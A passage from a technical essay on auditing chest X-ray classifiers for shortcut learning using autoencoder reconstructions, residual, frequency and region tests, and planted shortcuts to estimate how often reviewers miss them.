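| XRV-all | Cardiomegaly | 0.53 → 0.40 | 0.19 → 0.13 | 0.34 → 0.27 | 21% |
| XRV-all | Effusion | 0.55 → 0.45 | 0.22 → 0.19 | 0.33 → 0.26 | 21% |
| XRV-all | Lung opacity | 0.64 → 0.53 | 0.29 → 0.28 | 0.35 → 0.25 | 29% |
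| XRV-all | Mass | 0.61 → 0.49 | 0.41 → 0.37 | 0.20 → 0.12 | 40% |
| XRV-all | Pneumothorax | 0.49 → 0.43 | 0.34 → 0.28 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0% |
| XRV-mimic_ch | Atelectasis | 0.55 → 0.42 | 0.45 → 0.37 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 50% |
| XRV-mimic_ch | Cardiomegaly | 0.60 → 0.57 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 0.18 → 0.17 | 6% |
| XRV-mimic_ch | Effusion | 0.60 → 0.48 | 0.33 → 0.26 | 0.27 → 0.22 | 19% |
| XRV-mimic_ch | Lung opacity | 0.59 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.24 | 0.21 → 0.15 | 29% |
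| XRV-mimic_ch | Pneumothorax | 0.54 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.40 | 0.08 → 0.05 | 38% |
| JF Healthcare | Atelectasis | 0.47 → 0.36 | 0.30 → 0.34 | 0.17 → 0.02 | 88% |
| JF Healthcare | Cardiomegaly | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.29 → 0.36 | 0.41 → 0.14 | 66% |
| JF Healthcare | Effusion | 0.54 → 0.32 | 0.18 → 0.22 | 0.36 → 0.10 | 72% |

The last two columns are calculated from the means that Cohen and colleagues published, and do not appear in their paper. Those means have only two decimals. This makes little difference for JF Healthcare on effusion, where the loss must be between 69% and 76%, but for XRV-mimic_ch on pneumothorax the loss could be anywhere from 14% to 56%.

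On average, reconstruction lowered the scores by 0.12 for films with the condition and 0.04 for films without it. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the autoencoder seems to remove some features that cause high predictions. The 0.04 average combines a fall in scores for the two XRV classifiers with a rise for JF Healthcare's.

The difference between the two groups' changes in score is more informative than the fall in either group. XRV-all's scores for atelectasis fell by 0.13 on films with the condition and by 0.11 on films without it, so most of the fall has little to do with atelectasis. With JF Healthcare's classifier, the two groups' scores moved closer together, so reconstruction removed much of what had separated them.

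For effusion, the class difference in JF Healthcare's scores fell from 0.36 on photographs to 0.10 on reconstructions, or 28% of its original size. The counterfactual search explains only the scores on reconstructions, so its explanation can't support a claim that the classifier relies mainly on fluid, even if a counterfactual shows the fluid disappearing. The classifier may well respond to fluid, but the auditor should find out what inversion removed before showing anyone the counterfactual images.

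XRV-all's class difference for cardiomegaly fell only 21%, from 0.34 to 0.27. If its counterfactuals consistently show the heart shrinking, they probably cover much of what separates the two groups in the classifier's scores. The missing 21% could still be a shortcut. Part of the remaining 79% could be one too, if the autoencoder can draw it, but then the auditor has at least some chance of seeing it in the pictures.

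The auditor should also compute the AUC on both sets of images, because scores can shift without changing the ranking. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) observed this when they moved a classifier to another hospital in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* At a fixed threshold, the share of fluid-filled lungs it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, even though its AUC for that condition remained above 0.82. If reconstruction has a similar effect, a large score gap may come from an overall shift in the scores that leaves most of the class information intact.

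It is unclear why JF Healthcare's classifier lost so much more than the others. It was trained on Stanford films, which were not among the four collections used to train the autoencoder, so the autoencoder may have been worse at reproducing the cues the classifier used. But XRV-all was also trained partly on Stanford films, and it lost less. The classifiers also came from different groups, and JF Healthcare's may have been more sensitive to blur.

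### Why the smallest gap is not always best

Cohen and colleagues' warning about decoders that are not expressive enough might suggest making the autoencoder's bottleneck, the code between its encoder and decoder, as large as possible. They varied the bottleneck's size and examined the resulting explanations of XRV-all's predictions of an enlarged heart.

When the bottleneck was too small, the reconstructions lost small features such as ribs. At somewhat larger sizes, the search appeared to control the size of the heart. Large bottlenecks reproduced the X-rays more accurately but gave worse explanations. The changes were spotty and lay around the heart, but they did not clearly make the disease better or worse. The other experiments used a bottleneck of 4,608 numbers.

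The researchers suggest that minimising small errors late in training reduces control over the major features of an image. They judged this largely by eye. Measuring the overlap between the highlighted areas and boxes that experts had drawn around the heart led to a different conclusion. They report more overlap with larger bottlenecks, though their plots for ten films show no strong trend.

The experiment matters to an auditor who wants to close the gap between the classifier's scores on photographs and on their reconstructions. A generator that could copy every pixel would have no gap, but it would also allow adversarial examples again. Training the generator to preserve the classifier's scores could also reduce the gap, but this has its own drawbacks. An explanation can't be complete unless the gap is small, but a small gap doesn't make the explanation easy to understand.

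The result also applies only to the diseases tested. Cohen and colleagues tuned the bottleneck to the diseases they studied and expected it to represent others less well. An auditor who adds a new disease to the classifier therefore has to measure the gap again.

### How the check can mislead

Reconstructions are often slightly blurred, and blur alone can change a score. Gichoya and colleagues found that blurring chest films cut the AUC for predicting race from above 0.95 to between 0.64 and 0.72. A useful control is to blur each photograph until its fine detail is as weak as the reconstruction's, then score it. If the score falls as far as it did on the reconstruction, blur is enough to explain the gap, without a missing letter or tube. The classifier may still depend on scanner grain, because blurring removes that too.

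The lost cue may also be a sign of real disease. XRV-all lost 40% of its class difference for masses, and an autoencoder might smooth away a small mass with a fine outline. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) describes cases in which the classifier mistook a port, an implanted device for giving drugs, for a mass. The counterfactual revealed the mistake by shrinking the port. So the autoencoder could draw at least some devices, and the missing 40% is not necessarily made up of them. The score gap measures how much is missing from the explanation, but not whether the missing part is a shortcut.

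An average can hide a large change in a small group of images. If 5% of films carry a letter, and losing it in reconstruction lowers their scores by 0.6, the overall mean falls by only 0.03. Cohen and colleagues found an average change larger than this in films without the condition. Rises and falls can also cancel out. The auditor should plot the gap for each image, look at the largest gaps in both directions, and compare the gaps across hospitals, across machines, and between bedside and other films. The auditor should then test anything the most affected films have in common on new films, because a few dozen images will nearly always share something by chance.

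Chapagai and colleagues give a real example of such cancelling, though they measured how strongly heatmaps concentrated on the chest, not score gaps. For one network, the figure pooled across conditions fell by only 0.010 between the training hospital and Stanford. But the heatmaps were less concentrated at Stanford for five of the six conditions tested, with a fall of 0.230 for enlarged hearts. These changes barely showed in the pooled figure because the two hospitals had different mixes of conditions.

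Finally, equal scores can come from different cues. In the invented example, a film with the letter and an opacity of 0.2 scores 2.6. A reconstruction that loses the letter but clouds the lungs to an opacity of 0.87 also scores 2.6. The score gap is zero, although in the reconstruction the classifier is responding to disease that the patient doesn't have.

Something similar could affect XRV-all's results for pneumothorax, where the class difference stayed at 0.15. One radiologist suspected this classifier of relying on chest tubes. The autoencoder may have reproduced the tubes, the classifier may not have used them, or some other change may have offset their loss. An auditor could train a separate classifier to detect chest tubes and run it on both the photographs and the reconstructions. If its scores collapse on the reconstructions, the autoencoder has left the tubes out.

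Comparing the classifier's internal features is a more general option. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Verjans and Liao (2025) argue that counterfactual methods that depend on separate encoders and generators neglect the classifier's own feature space. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) compared the 1,024 numbers that a network computed just before its final layer for whole films with those for partly masked films. Comparing photographs with reconstructions in the same way could reveal a change even when their scores are equal, although some of the difference would come from features with little effect on the classifier's answer.

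### Moving residuals between patients

A large score gap does not show which part of the residual matters. Adding the whole residual to its own reconstruction only reproduces the photograph, so it provides no new information. A more informative test is to add residuals from films with the disease to reconstructions of films without it.

Let $\hat x_n$ be the reconstruction of a negative film, $r_p$ the residual from a positive film and $r_m$ the residual from a different negative film. The effect of the positive residuals is

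$$T = \text{mean } f(\hat x_n + r_p) - \text{mean } f(\hat x_n + r_m).$$

The control matters because any residual from another patient adds faint rib edges that don't line up with the recipient's ribs. These edges may change the score, but they should do so in both halves of the comparison. In the invented example, a healthy patient's reconstruction has an opacity of 0.1 and scores 0.3. Adding the first patient's residual, which contains the letter, raises the score to 2.3. Adding a negative residual without a letter leaves it at 0.3, so $T$ is 2.0.

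A clearly positive $T$ suggests a cue that still affects the classifier on another patient's anatomy, such as text, a tube or scanner noise. It could also come from disease that the generator failed to draw. If $T$ is near zero despite a large score gap, the cue may depend on its fit with the patient's own anatomy, as the outline of an enlarged heart would, or the misplaced edges may have disturbed the classifier so much that it no longer responds to the cue.

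Repeating the test with films from a single machine helps identify scanner traces. If $T$ disappears, the difference between the groups probably came from the machines or the hospitals that own them. If $T$ remains, the auditor should look for the disease itself or something that accompanies it even on that machine, such as a "PORTABLE" label or a chest tube.

Exchanging residuals this way is a proposed test for shortcuts, not an established one, but related experiments suggest that residuals can hold information a classifier uses. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) studies faint patterns that people add to images to make the images useless for training. When the researchers restricted the information in an autoencoder's code, much of the added pattern stayed in the residual.

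Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Class-Disentanglement and Applications in Adversarial Detection and Defense*, come closer. They divided each image into a reconstruction and a residual, then tested ordinary classifiers on each part:

| Test images | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Larger photographs (a subset of ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 96.0% | 82.5% |
| Residuals alone | 92.7% | 11.2% |
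| Reconstructions alone | 18.9% | 65.3% |

On the small photographs, almost everything the classifier used was in the residual. But Yang and colleagues had trained the autoencoder to push class information into the residual, so an ordinary inversion would probably lose much less. The reconstructions still contained useful information, since a classifier trained on them identified 75.3% of them correctly. The classifier trained on photographs had learned to use other information.

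The results for the larger photographs show why an auditor shouldn't score residuals on their own. The ordinary classifier was right for only 11.2% of these residuals, while a classifier trained on residuals was right for 82.1%. The residuals contained the information, but the ordinary classifier could not use it in such unfamiliar pictures. Adding the residual to a reconstruction gives the classifier something closer to a normal photograph.

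### Testing frequency bands

The next step returns each residual to its own reconstruction in parts. With a Fourier transform, the auditor can split the residual $r$ into low, middle and high frequencies, add one band $r_b$ at a time to the reconstruction $\hat x$, and calculate how much of the score gap it closes:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{f(\hat x + r_b) - f(\hat x)}{f(x) - f(\hat x)}.$$

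The result is 0 if the band has no effect and 1 if it restores the photograph's full score. It is meaningful only for images with a large gap, because dividing by a number close to zero gives erratic values. The edges are less of a problem here, since the residual and the reconstruction come from the same patient.

If high frequencies restore the score, the cue is probably noise, grain or very fine lines. If low frequencies restore it, the cue is more likely to be brightness, the patient's position or a broad shadow. Text may appear in several bands, because a letter has both a solid shape and sharp edges. This is only a guide, since signs of disease can also appear in any band.

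The shares need not add up to 1. Suppose a classifier responds fully to a letter if it detects either the edges or the solid shape. Adding either band to the reconstruction then restores the whole score, but removing either one from the photograph has no effect. If the classifier needs both parts, neither band alone restores the score, but removing either one lowers it. The auditor should therefore test both adding bands to the reconstruction and removing them from the photograph.

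A further control can test whether the classifier responds to noise or to shapes. The auditor keeps the strength of every wave in the high band but shifts each wave by a random amount, which destroys any lines or letters. If the altered band still restores the score, the classifier is responding to the amount of grain. If it doesn't, the arrangement of the waves matters, and the cue might be a thin wire or one scanner's fixed pattern.

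Splitting the residual in this way is a proposal, but Gichoya and colleagues have published similar filtering experiments on whole films, including some that kept or removed a single band. They trained networks on the low-frequency and high-frequency films, so their results show where information about race is available. An auditor wants to know what one existing classifier uses, and so needs to keep that classifier unchanged throughout.

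### Testing regions

The auditor can repeat the calculation for parts of the film, restoring the residual only in the corners, then only along the borders, then only in the lungs. Softening the edges of each region avoids a sharp boundary that might itself affect the score. Random regions of the same size provide a control, like the random patches in the COVID-19 marker experiment.

If a corner restores the score, the most likely cue is a side marker or label. If a border restores it, the cue may be the edge of the film or the position of the shoulders. If the lungs restore it, the classifier could still be using a shortcut, because that region may contain tubes and scanner noise as well as disease. If many separate regions each restore a little of the score, the cue is probably spread over the film.

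Sourget and colleagues published a region test that used whole photographs, without residuals or reconstructions. They trained networks on ordinary chest films to detect five conditions, then hid either the lungs or everything else. For every condition, the networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. The result for pneumonia is especially worrying, because its signs should be in the lungs. When they gradually enlarged the mask over the lungs, the AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the mask covered the whole film.

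Part of this has innocent explanations. An enlarged heart lies mostly outside the lung mask, and fluid around the lungs can extend beyond it. Cutting out the lungs along their exact outline also creates unnatural edges and leaves their shape visible. Sourget and colleagues therefore also trained and tested networks on films with a rectangular box over the lungs. These networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray. The rest of the film evidently contained information beyond those three facts.

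Removing one region at a time can miss a cue that appears in many places. Gichoya and colleagues could remove any one of nine squares from an X-ray with little effect on the prediction of race, even though one square alone was usually enough to predict it. Testing only by removal would wrongly suggest that none of the squares mattered. Restoring one region at a time avoids this error.

Combining the region and frequency tests narrows the possibilities further. Each interpretation below is a proposal that needs to be confirmed by editing the photograph.

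| What restores the score | Likely cue | Edit to the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| One corner, in several bands | Side marker or other text | Paint out the letter, or replace it with one from a film of the other class |
| The borders, in low frequencies | Film edge or position of the body | Crop or shift the film |
| The lungs, in low frequencies | Disease, or a difference in exposure | Change the overall brightness without altering the shape of any shadow |
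| Thin lines in the lungs | Tube, wire or fine sign of disease | Remove the visible tube and fill in the background |
| The whole film, in high frequencies | Scanner noise or sharpness | Replace the grain with that of another machine |
| The whole film, in low frequencies | Exposure or contrast | Match the brightness of films from the other class |

### Editing the photograph

In the residual tests, the classifier still scores artificial pictures. Editing the photograph itself changes less and keeps every other cue, including those the generator couldn't reproduce. The auditor does this last because they first need to know what to edit.

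An auditor can test a suspected marker by removing it from positive films and adding it to negative ones. If removing it lowers the score and adding it raises the score, while similar edits elsewhere have little effect, the classifier uses the marker on those films. If only removal changes the score, the marker may matter only in combination with something else on the positive films. If neither edit changes the score, the corner probably contains another cue, or the edit has left enough of the letter for the classifier to respond to.

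In *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, Hinns and Martens (2024) apply direct edits to whole datasets. Their program divides each photograph into named parts, such as "grass" or "rock", edits one part at a time and counts how often the classifier's prediction changes. In a simple test, they gave each handwritten digit its own background colour. For every digit, all the prediction changes they found came from changing the background colour, so the classifier clearly depended on it.

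The choice of edit affects the result. Hinns and Martens warn that blurring may not hide a watermark, which would make a classifier that uses it look sound. Blurring fur can alter the texture so much that the classifier's answer may change even if the animal isn't a shortcut. To remove a watermark, they recommend filling in the area with a generative model. This brings back some of the original difficulty, because the new patch may contain a faint texture of its own. Filling in an equally large area of plain background the same way shows whether the patch alone affects the score.

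The program also has to find the part before it can edit it. Hinns and Martens note that standard segmentation models trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with 133 labels, cannot detect a watermark. A hospital would need a model that recognises side markers and tubes, or someone to outline them by hand. Scanner noise has no outline, so the auditor would have to swap the grain between whole films, using pairs from the same machine as a control. In every case, the auditor should confirm a cue on different films from those that first suggested it.

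## Planting a known shortcut to measure the miss rate

The score gap measures how much inversion reduced the classifier's response, not how often a person looking at the explanations would find a shortcut. Even when inversion preserves a letter, the viewer may not report it, because the search changed the lungs instead or the viewer overlooked the letter.

An auditor can directly measure how often viewers miss a shortcut by deliberately adding one to the training data. Because the auditor knows what this *planted shortcut* is, they can check whether viewers report it. The *miss rate* is the share of planted shortcuts that the classifier uses and viewers fail to report. None of the studies described below runs the full test on a GAN, so the protocol that follows is a proposal that combines their methods.

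### Choosing and planting the cues

The cues should differ in how a GAN is likely to lose them. A stamped letter tests whether the GAN loses small objects, and a faint noise pattern tests whether it loses fine detail. A slight blur tests whether the generator's own softness hides a difference in sharpness. Most generators can easily draw a colour shift (or a brightness shift, on X-rays), so if viewers miss it, the problem is probably with the search or the viewers.

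For each cue, the auditor trains classifiers at several strengths of correlation. Suppose the training set has 1,000 films with pneumonia and 1,000 without:

| Level | Films with pneumonia that carry the letter | Films without pneumonia that carry the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 500 |
| 75% | 750 | 250 |
| 95% | 950 | 50 |

Half of all the films carry the letter at every level, so only its association with pneumonia changes. At 50% the letter does not help predict pneumonia, so those classifiers serve as controls. They are needed because a stamped letter looks odd, and viewers may name it merely because they noticed it. If viewers name it just as often for the controls, the explanations have not revealed the shortcut. A second set of control classifiers, trained on unaltered films, shows how often viewers raise false alarms in ordinary use.

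A letter on half of all films is much more common than most natural markers, so a GAN is less likely to drop it. The auditor should also try a rare version that puts the letter on 95 films with pneumonia and 5 without.

Some classifiers will not learn the planted cue, and a report of "no shortcut" is correct for them. The auditor should test each classifier on new images with and without the cue, and calculate the miss rate only from those whose outputs depend on it. Comparing AUC on biased and balanced test images is weaker evidence. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* that if pacemakers usually appear on the same films as text markers, a fall in AUC cannot show which of the two the classifier uses.

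### Whether to train the generator on the altered images

A GAN trained only on the original films probably cannot generate the planted letter, because the letter never appeared in its training data, whereas one trained on the altered films may have learned to generate it. The two GANs can give very different miss rates, and the right choice depends on the audit that the test is meant to imitate.

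If the auditor normally trains the GAN on the same films as the classifier, the planted cue should be in the GAN's training data, because a natural shortcut would be. If the auditor normally uses a GAN from another hospital, the cue should be absent from that data. Testing both kinds of GAN is better still. Suppose viewers find 14 of 20 cues with a GAN trained on the altered films and 5 of 20 with a GAN trained elsewhere. The difference suggests that training on films containing the cue matters a great deal, but the 6 cues missed even with that training need another explanation.

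An auditor can find where each planted cue was lost by running a detector for it, like the one suggested earlier for chest tubes, on the photograph, the reconstruction and the counterfactual. Of the 6 misses, inversion might have removed the cue in 3, the search might have left it unchanged in 2, and viewers might have overlooked a visible change in 1. Only the 3 misses from inversion could point to a problem with the generator.

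### Asking viewers who do not know the answer

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) shows why the viewers must not know the cue. The researchers planted shortcuts and randomly divided practitioners into two groups, telling one about possible shortcuts and the other nothing. None of the explanation methods was effective for the uninformed group. The researchers conclude that explanations can confirm a visible shortcut if the practitioner already knows what it is. They tested heatmaps and other kinds of explanation, but not counterfactual images, so the result may not carry over to those.

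*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It measured how much information explanations contain about whether a classifier uses a shortcut, and found a significant amount even when nobody had specified the shortcut in advance. Both results can be true, because a difference that a program can measure may mean nothing to a person. An auditor who relies on people to read the explanations therefore needs to know how often people miss the shortcut.

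The viewers should therefore write down in their own words what the classifier seems to use, without a list to choose from. Someone who doesn't know which classifier produced the pictures then compares the answers with the planted cue, using rules fixed in advance. Once the viewers have answered, the auditor can reveal the cue and ask whether they see it change. If they do, the change was visible but they had overlooked it.

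*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* is a useful model for the rest of the design. Its classifier distinguished two invented animals, "Peeky" and "Stretchy", and the researchers controlled which features it could exploit. They randomly assigned each participant to counterfactuals, prototypes (another kind of explanation), or a baseline that let people compare images and the classifier's predictions. Participants had to watch tutorial videos and pass comprehension tests. The researchers expected counterfactuals to beat the baseline, but overall the two performed about equally. Without a baseline, an auditor might credit the GAN with discoveries that people would have made by looking at the photographs.

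Viewers in the test should also see as many counterfactuals as they would in a real audit, because the number affects their chance of seeing the shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* notes that an explanation can look valid simply because that particular image lacks the cue. If the letter changes in only 5% of counterfactuals, a set of 10 has a 40% chance of including an example, and a set of 45 has a 90% chance.

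### Studies in which the search had to find the cue

In their paper on designing counterfactual explainers, Bender and colleagues used three planted shortcuts. They pasted a copyright tag onto photos of celebrity faces so that it tended to appear with smiles. They assembled tissue images so that the cancerous samples came from one hospital and the benign ones from another. They also used a synthetic dataset called Square, in which the classifier should classify by the brightness of a small square but learns to use the background instead. Four numbers determine each Square image, so the researchers could measure exactly what a counterfactual had changed.

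They compared four explainers, all of which use diffusion models. Instead of people, a program with access to the right answers judged each counterfactual. If the classifier's answer had flipped but the real feature had not changed, the picture revealed a shortcut, and the program proposed it as a training image with its original label. The researchers then retrained the classifier and tested it on images without the planted correlation. They called the share of errors that this removed the *gain*:

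$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{\text{error rate before}}.$$

The table gives the flip rate and then the gain for each explainer, both in percent. The classifier is the same type of network throughout.

| Explainer | Copyright tag | Background (Square) | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0, 37.8 | 3.4, 0.0 | 56.5, 7.0 |
| DiME | 88.5, 3.0 | 31.9, 9.3 | 93.0, −3.8 |
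| FastDiME | 57.5, 8.3 | 24.0, −3.3 | 77.5, 16.3 |
| SCE, their own method | 94.0, 69.6 | 100.0, 93.4 | 53.0, 22.0 |

On the hospital shortcut, DiME had the highest flip rate and the lowest gain, so an auditor who chose an explainer by its flip rate would have picked the least useful one. In DiME's successful flips on Square, the background was never the dominant change, although the classifier had learned to depend on it.

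The gain doesn't measure how often the shortcut is found, because it also depends on how well retraining works. People would probably learn less from the same images than the program that judged them, which had privileged knowledge and didn't get tired or overlook anything.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 1,000 training images and a correlation of 0.96. It measured accuracy for each class with and without the cue and averaged the four results, so guessing would give 50%.

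| Pictures used for retraining | Copyright tag | Background (Square) | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 51.1% | 55.3% |
| ACE | 79.4% | 51.1% | 55.3% |
| DiME | 62.1% | 51.1% | 48.4% |
| FastDiME | 60.6% | 88.1% | 50.8% |
| SCE | 79.6% | 94.5% | 78.7% |

ACE was as good as SCE for the tag and useless for the other two cues. FastDiME was good for the background and harmful for the hospital cue. An explainer's performance on one kind of cue therefore does little to predict its performance on another.

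The two papers also report different results for FastDiME on Square. In the first, its pictures made the classifier slightly worse. In the second, they removed about 76% of the classifier's error, based on the published accuracies. The papers measured accuracy differently and may have differed in other settings, but a gap this large suggests that an auditor should not rely on a published miss rate, even one measured with the same explainer and dataset.

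The second paper also included a small test with a human judge on Square, at a weaker correlation of 0.6. The person's feedback improved the classifier, though less than the all-knowing program's did, while random feedback reduced its accuracy to chance. The person only had to say whether the real feature had changed. This is easier than naming the shortcut, since a doctor can notice that the lungs look just as ill without knowing what made the classifier change its answer. The protocol should record separately whether viewers noticed a problem and whether they identified the shortcut.

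The 2026 reproducibility study mostly compares ways of correcting shortcuts once someone has labelled the affected images. To find shortcuts, it uses Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which makes a heatmap for every image and groups similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect each group. In a simple demonstration, the researchers coloured half of the handwritten zeros red, and SpRAy separated the zeros that the classifier recognised by colour from those it recognised by shape. On harder data, SpRAy worked less well for complex features and for shortcuts so strong that few images broke the pattern. The study doesn't report how often a person would have found the shortcut.

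It does rate counterfactual retraining as the most consistently effective correction. One of its two authors, Bender, also developed that method, so a test by an independent group would be more convincing.

### Studies that tested a suspected cue

Weng and colleagues instead measured how far a classifier's score moved when their program added or removed a cue that the researcher had named. To check the method, they trained classifiers on sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive images carried the cue. They selected photographs that already contained the cue instead of stamping it onto the pictures, which makes the planted shortcut more realistic.

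At 100%, the AUC was 0.98 on test images with the same bias but only 0.58 to 0.70 on balanced ones, so the classifiers had come to depend on the bias. The table shows the average absolute change in score when the program switched the cue in balanced test images.

| Label | Cue | Trained at 100% | Trained at 75% | Trained at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
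| Pneumothorax | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grew with the bias in every row, but it never fell to zero. The most biased pneumothorax classifier produced a change of 0.13, while the balanced age classifier produced 0.14. No single threshold would separate biased classifiers from balanced ones, so each cue needs its own controls. For rulers, the classifiers trained at 75% and 50% were almost indistinguishable.

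Weng and colleagues warn that their generator may change signs of the disease along with the cue. To limit this, they trained the network that guides the edit on images of diseased patients only, so it could not learn to associate the cue with the disease.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) used ten levels of bias. The diagnosis was effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the cue was the direction of the X-ray beam, which differs between patients who stand and those who lie down. At the lowest level, 17.9% of the back-to-front films and 9.9% of the front-to-back films showed effusion. At the highest, 81.0% of the back-to-front films and 0.6% of the front-to-back films did.

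The researchers redrew each test film as if the beam had come from the other side. The classifier changed its answer on 11% of films at the lowest level of bias and 47% at the highest, while its AUC on real films stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. As a control, they also flipped, shifted and recoloured the original films, and the share of changed answers stayed flat as the bias increased. The rise therefore reflects the change of view rather than a general sensitivity to edits.

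The 11% is harder to interpret because even the lowest level was not perfectly balanced, and the generator may have altered the fluid while changing the view. In a separate experiment in the same paper, classifiers trained at the highest level changed their answers on 59% of films on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across five training runs. An auditor who trained only one classifier per level could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the cue.

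*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020), an older example of the same kind of test, found that a classifier for attractiveness was biased with respect to pale skin but not necklaces. All three methods can measure reliance on a cue that someone has already thought of, but none would reveal a scanner trace that nobody had thought to test for.

| Study | Who or what judged the pictures | Did the method need the cue's name? |
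|---|---|---|
| *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* | Practitioners, some of them uninformed | Not for the uninformed group |
| *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* | Participants with no inside knowledge | No, but they judged particular attributes |
| Bender and colleagues, explainer design | A program with the right answers | No |
| Bender and colleagues, counterexamples | Mostly a program, with one small human test | No |
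| *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* | A clustering program, then a person | No |
| Weng and colleagues | The change in the classifier's score | Yes |
| *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* | The change in the classifier's answer | Yes |

Programs are cheaper than human viewers, but the result depends on the program. In the 2026 chest X-ray paper, six independent classifiers checked whether a generator had changed a film's effusion status. The success rate on identical films ranged from 32% to 47% depending on the classifier. The ranking of the generators hardly changed, so such programs are better suited to comparing explainers than to estimating a miss rate.

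### From a count to a probability

Suppose viewers find 14 of 20 planted shortcuts, or 70%. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 48% to 85%. This assumes 20 separately trained classifiers. Ten people judging the same two classifiers would also produce 20 answers, but those answers would not be independent, so the true uncertainty would be larger.

An auditor wants to know how likely a shortcut is after viewers have looked and reported none. This depends on three numbers: the chance of a shortcut before the audit, $p$; the share of shortcuts that viewers find, $d$; and the share of clean classifiers for which they wrongly report one, $a$. By Bayes' rule,

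$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{none reported}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-a)}.$$

With a prior chance of 30%, a find rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%, this is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.3}{0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.72} = 12.5\%.$$

If viewers find only 10% of shortcuts, the result is $0.27/0.90$, or 30%, the same as before the audit. Viewers then report a shortcut equally often whether or not there is one, so the lack of a report is not evidence either way.

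Because the find rate is uncertain, the remaining chance of a shortcut is too, ranging from about 20% at a find rate of 48% to about 7% at 85%. Twenty planted cues are enough to show that the explanations are of some use, but too few to determine where in this range the risk lies.

The false alarm rate has less influence on a clean report. If it were 30% instead of 10%, the remaining chance of a shortcut would rise only from 12.5% to 15.5%. It matters much more when viewers report a shortcut, because they would be right 75% of the time at a false alarm rate of 10% but only half the time at 30%. Some apparent false alarms may also be real discoveries, because a control classifier without a planted shortcut can still have a natural one. The auditor should test these reports by editing the photograph before counting them as errors.

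### A separate rate for each kind of cue

The 14 successes might consist of all 5 letters, all 5 colour shifts, 4 of the 5 blurs and none of the 5 noise patterns. The overall success rate would still be 70%, but that figure would be misleading for every scanner trace.

A combined rate can even hide a risk that has gone up. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a classifier uses a letter, a 10% chance that it uses scanner noise, and a 70% chance that it uses neither. Viewers find 90% of letters and 10% of noise patterns, and raise false alarms for 10% of clean classifiers. The chances of each situation together with a clean report are:

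| Situation | Before the audit | With a clean report | Share of all clean reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 20% | 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 | 2.7% |
| Scanner noise | 10% | 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 | 12.2% |
| Neither | 70% | 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63 | 85.1% |

The clean report makes a letter shortcut much less likely. The chance of a noise shortcut rises from 10% to 12.2%, because the audit has mostly ruled out letters without providing any evidence against noise.

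Estimating a separate find rate for each kind of cue requires more classifiers. If an auditor plants 5 noise patterns and finds none, the true find rate could still be as high as about 43%. Lowering that upper limit below 10% would take 35 failures in a row. An auditor who can't do this for every kind of cue might start with those that the score gap and the residual tests marked as likely losses.

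### Why planted cues may be easier to find

A planted cue usually correlates more strongly with the label than a natural one. In their main comparison, Bender and colleagues planted a cue that had a correlation of 0.96 with the label. They also studied a natural shortcut in images of rat ovaries. The classifier had to distinguish two types of follicle (the structures that contain egg cells) by their layers of cells, but size was an easier cue to use. The follicle's size was typical of its type in 1,235 of 1,507 images, a correlation of about 0.62. A classifier gains less from a weaker cue like this and may combine it with several others, so a counterfactual can flip the answer without changing the cue much.

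Planted cues are also more uniform than real ones. Radiographers place markers at various positions and angles, but the copyright tag is always in the same corner, which makes it easier for both the generator and the viewer. The reproducibility study also examines only one shortcut at a time, while a hospital's films may contain a marker, a tube and a scanner trace that all correlate with the same diagnosis.

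Auditors can only plant cues they have thought of, which tend to be cues that already have names. Nobody has yet identified the signal that reveals race in X-rays, so auditors could not plant it or expect a viewer to describe it. Viewers in an experiment also know that some classifiers may have been tampered with, so they probably look harder than they would in a routine audit.

Some planted cues could be harder to find than natural ones. A radiologist would recognise a chest tube at once, but an artificial noise pattern may resemble nothing a viewer has seen. Weng and colleagues avoided part of this problem by selecting real photographs, but that works only for cues that someone can already identify in the collection. In general, a high miss rate for conspicuous planted cues is strong evidence against an explainer, but a low miss rate is weaker evidence that it would reveal a shortcut nobody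 planted.

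## Changing the generator so that more cues can appear

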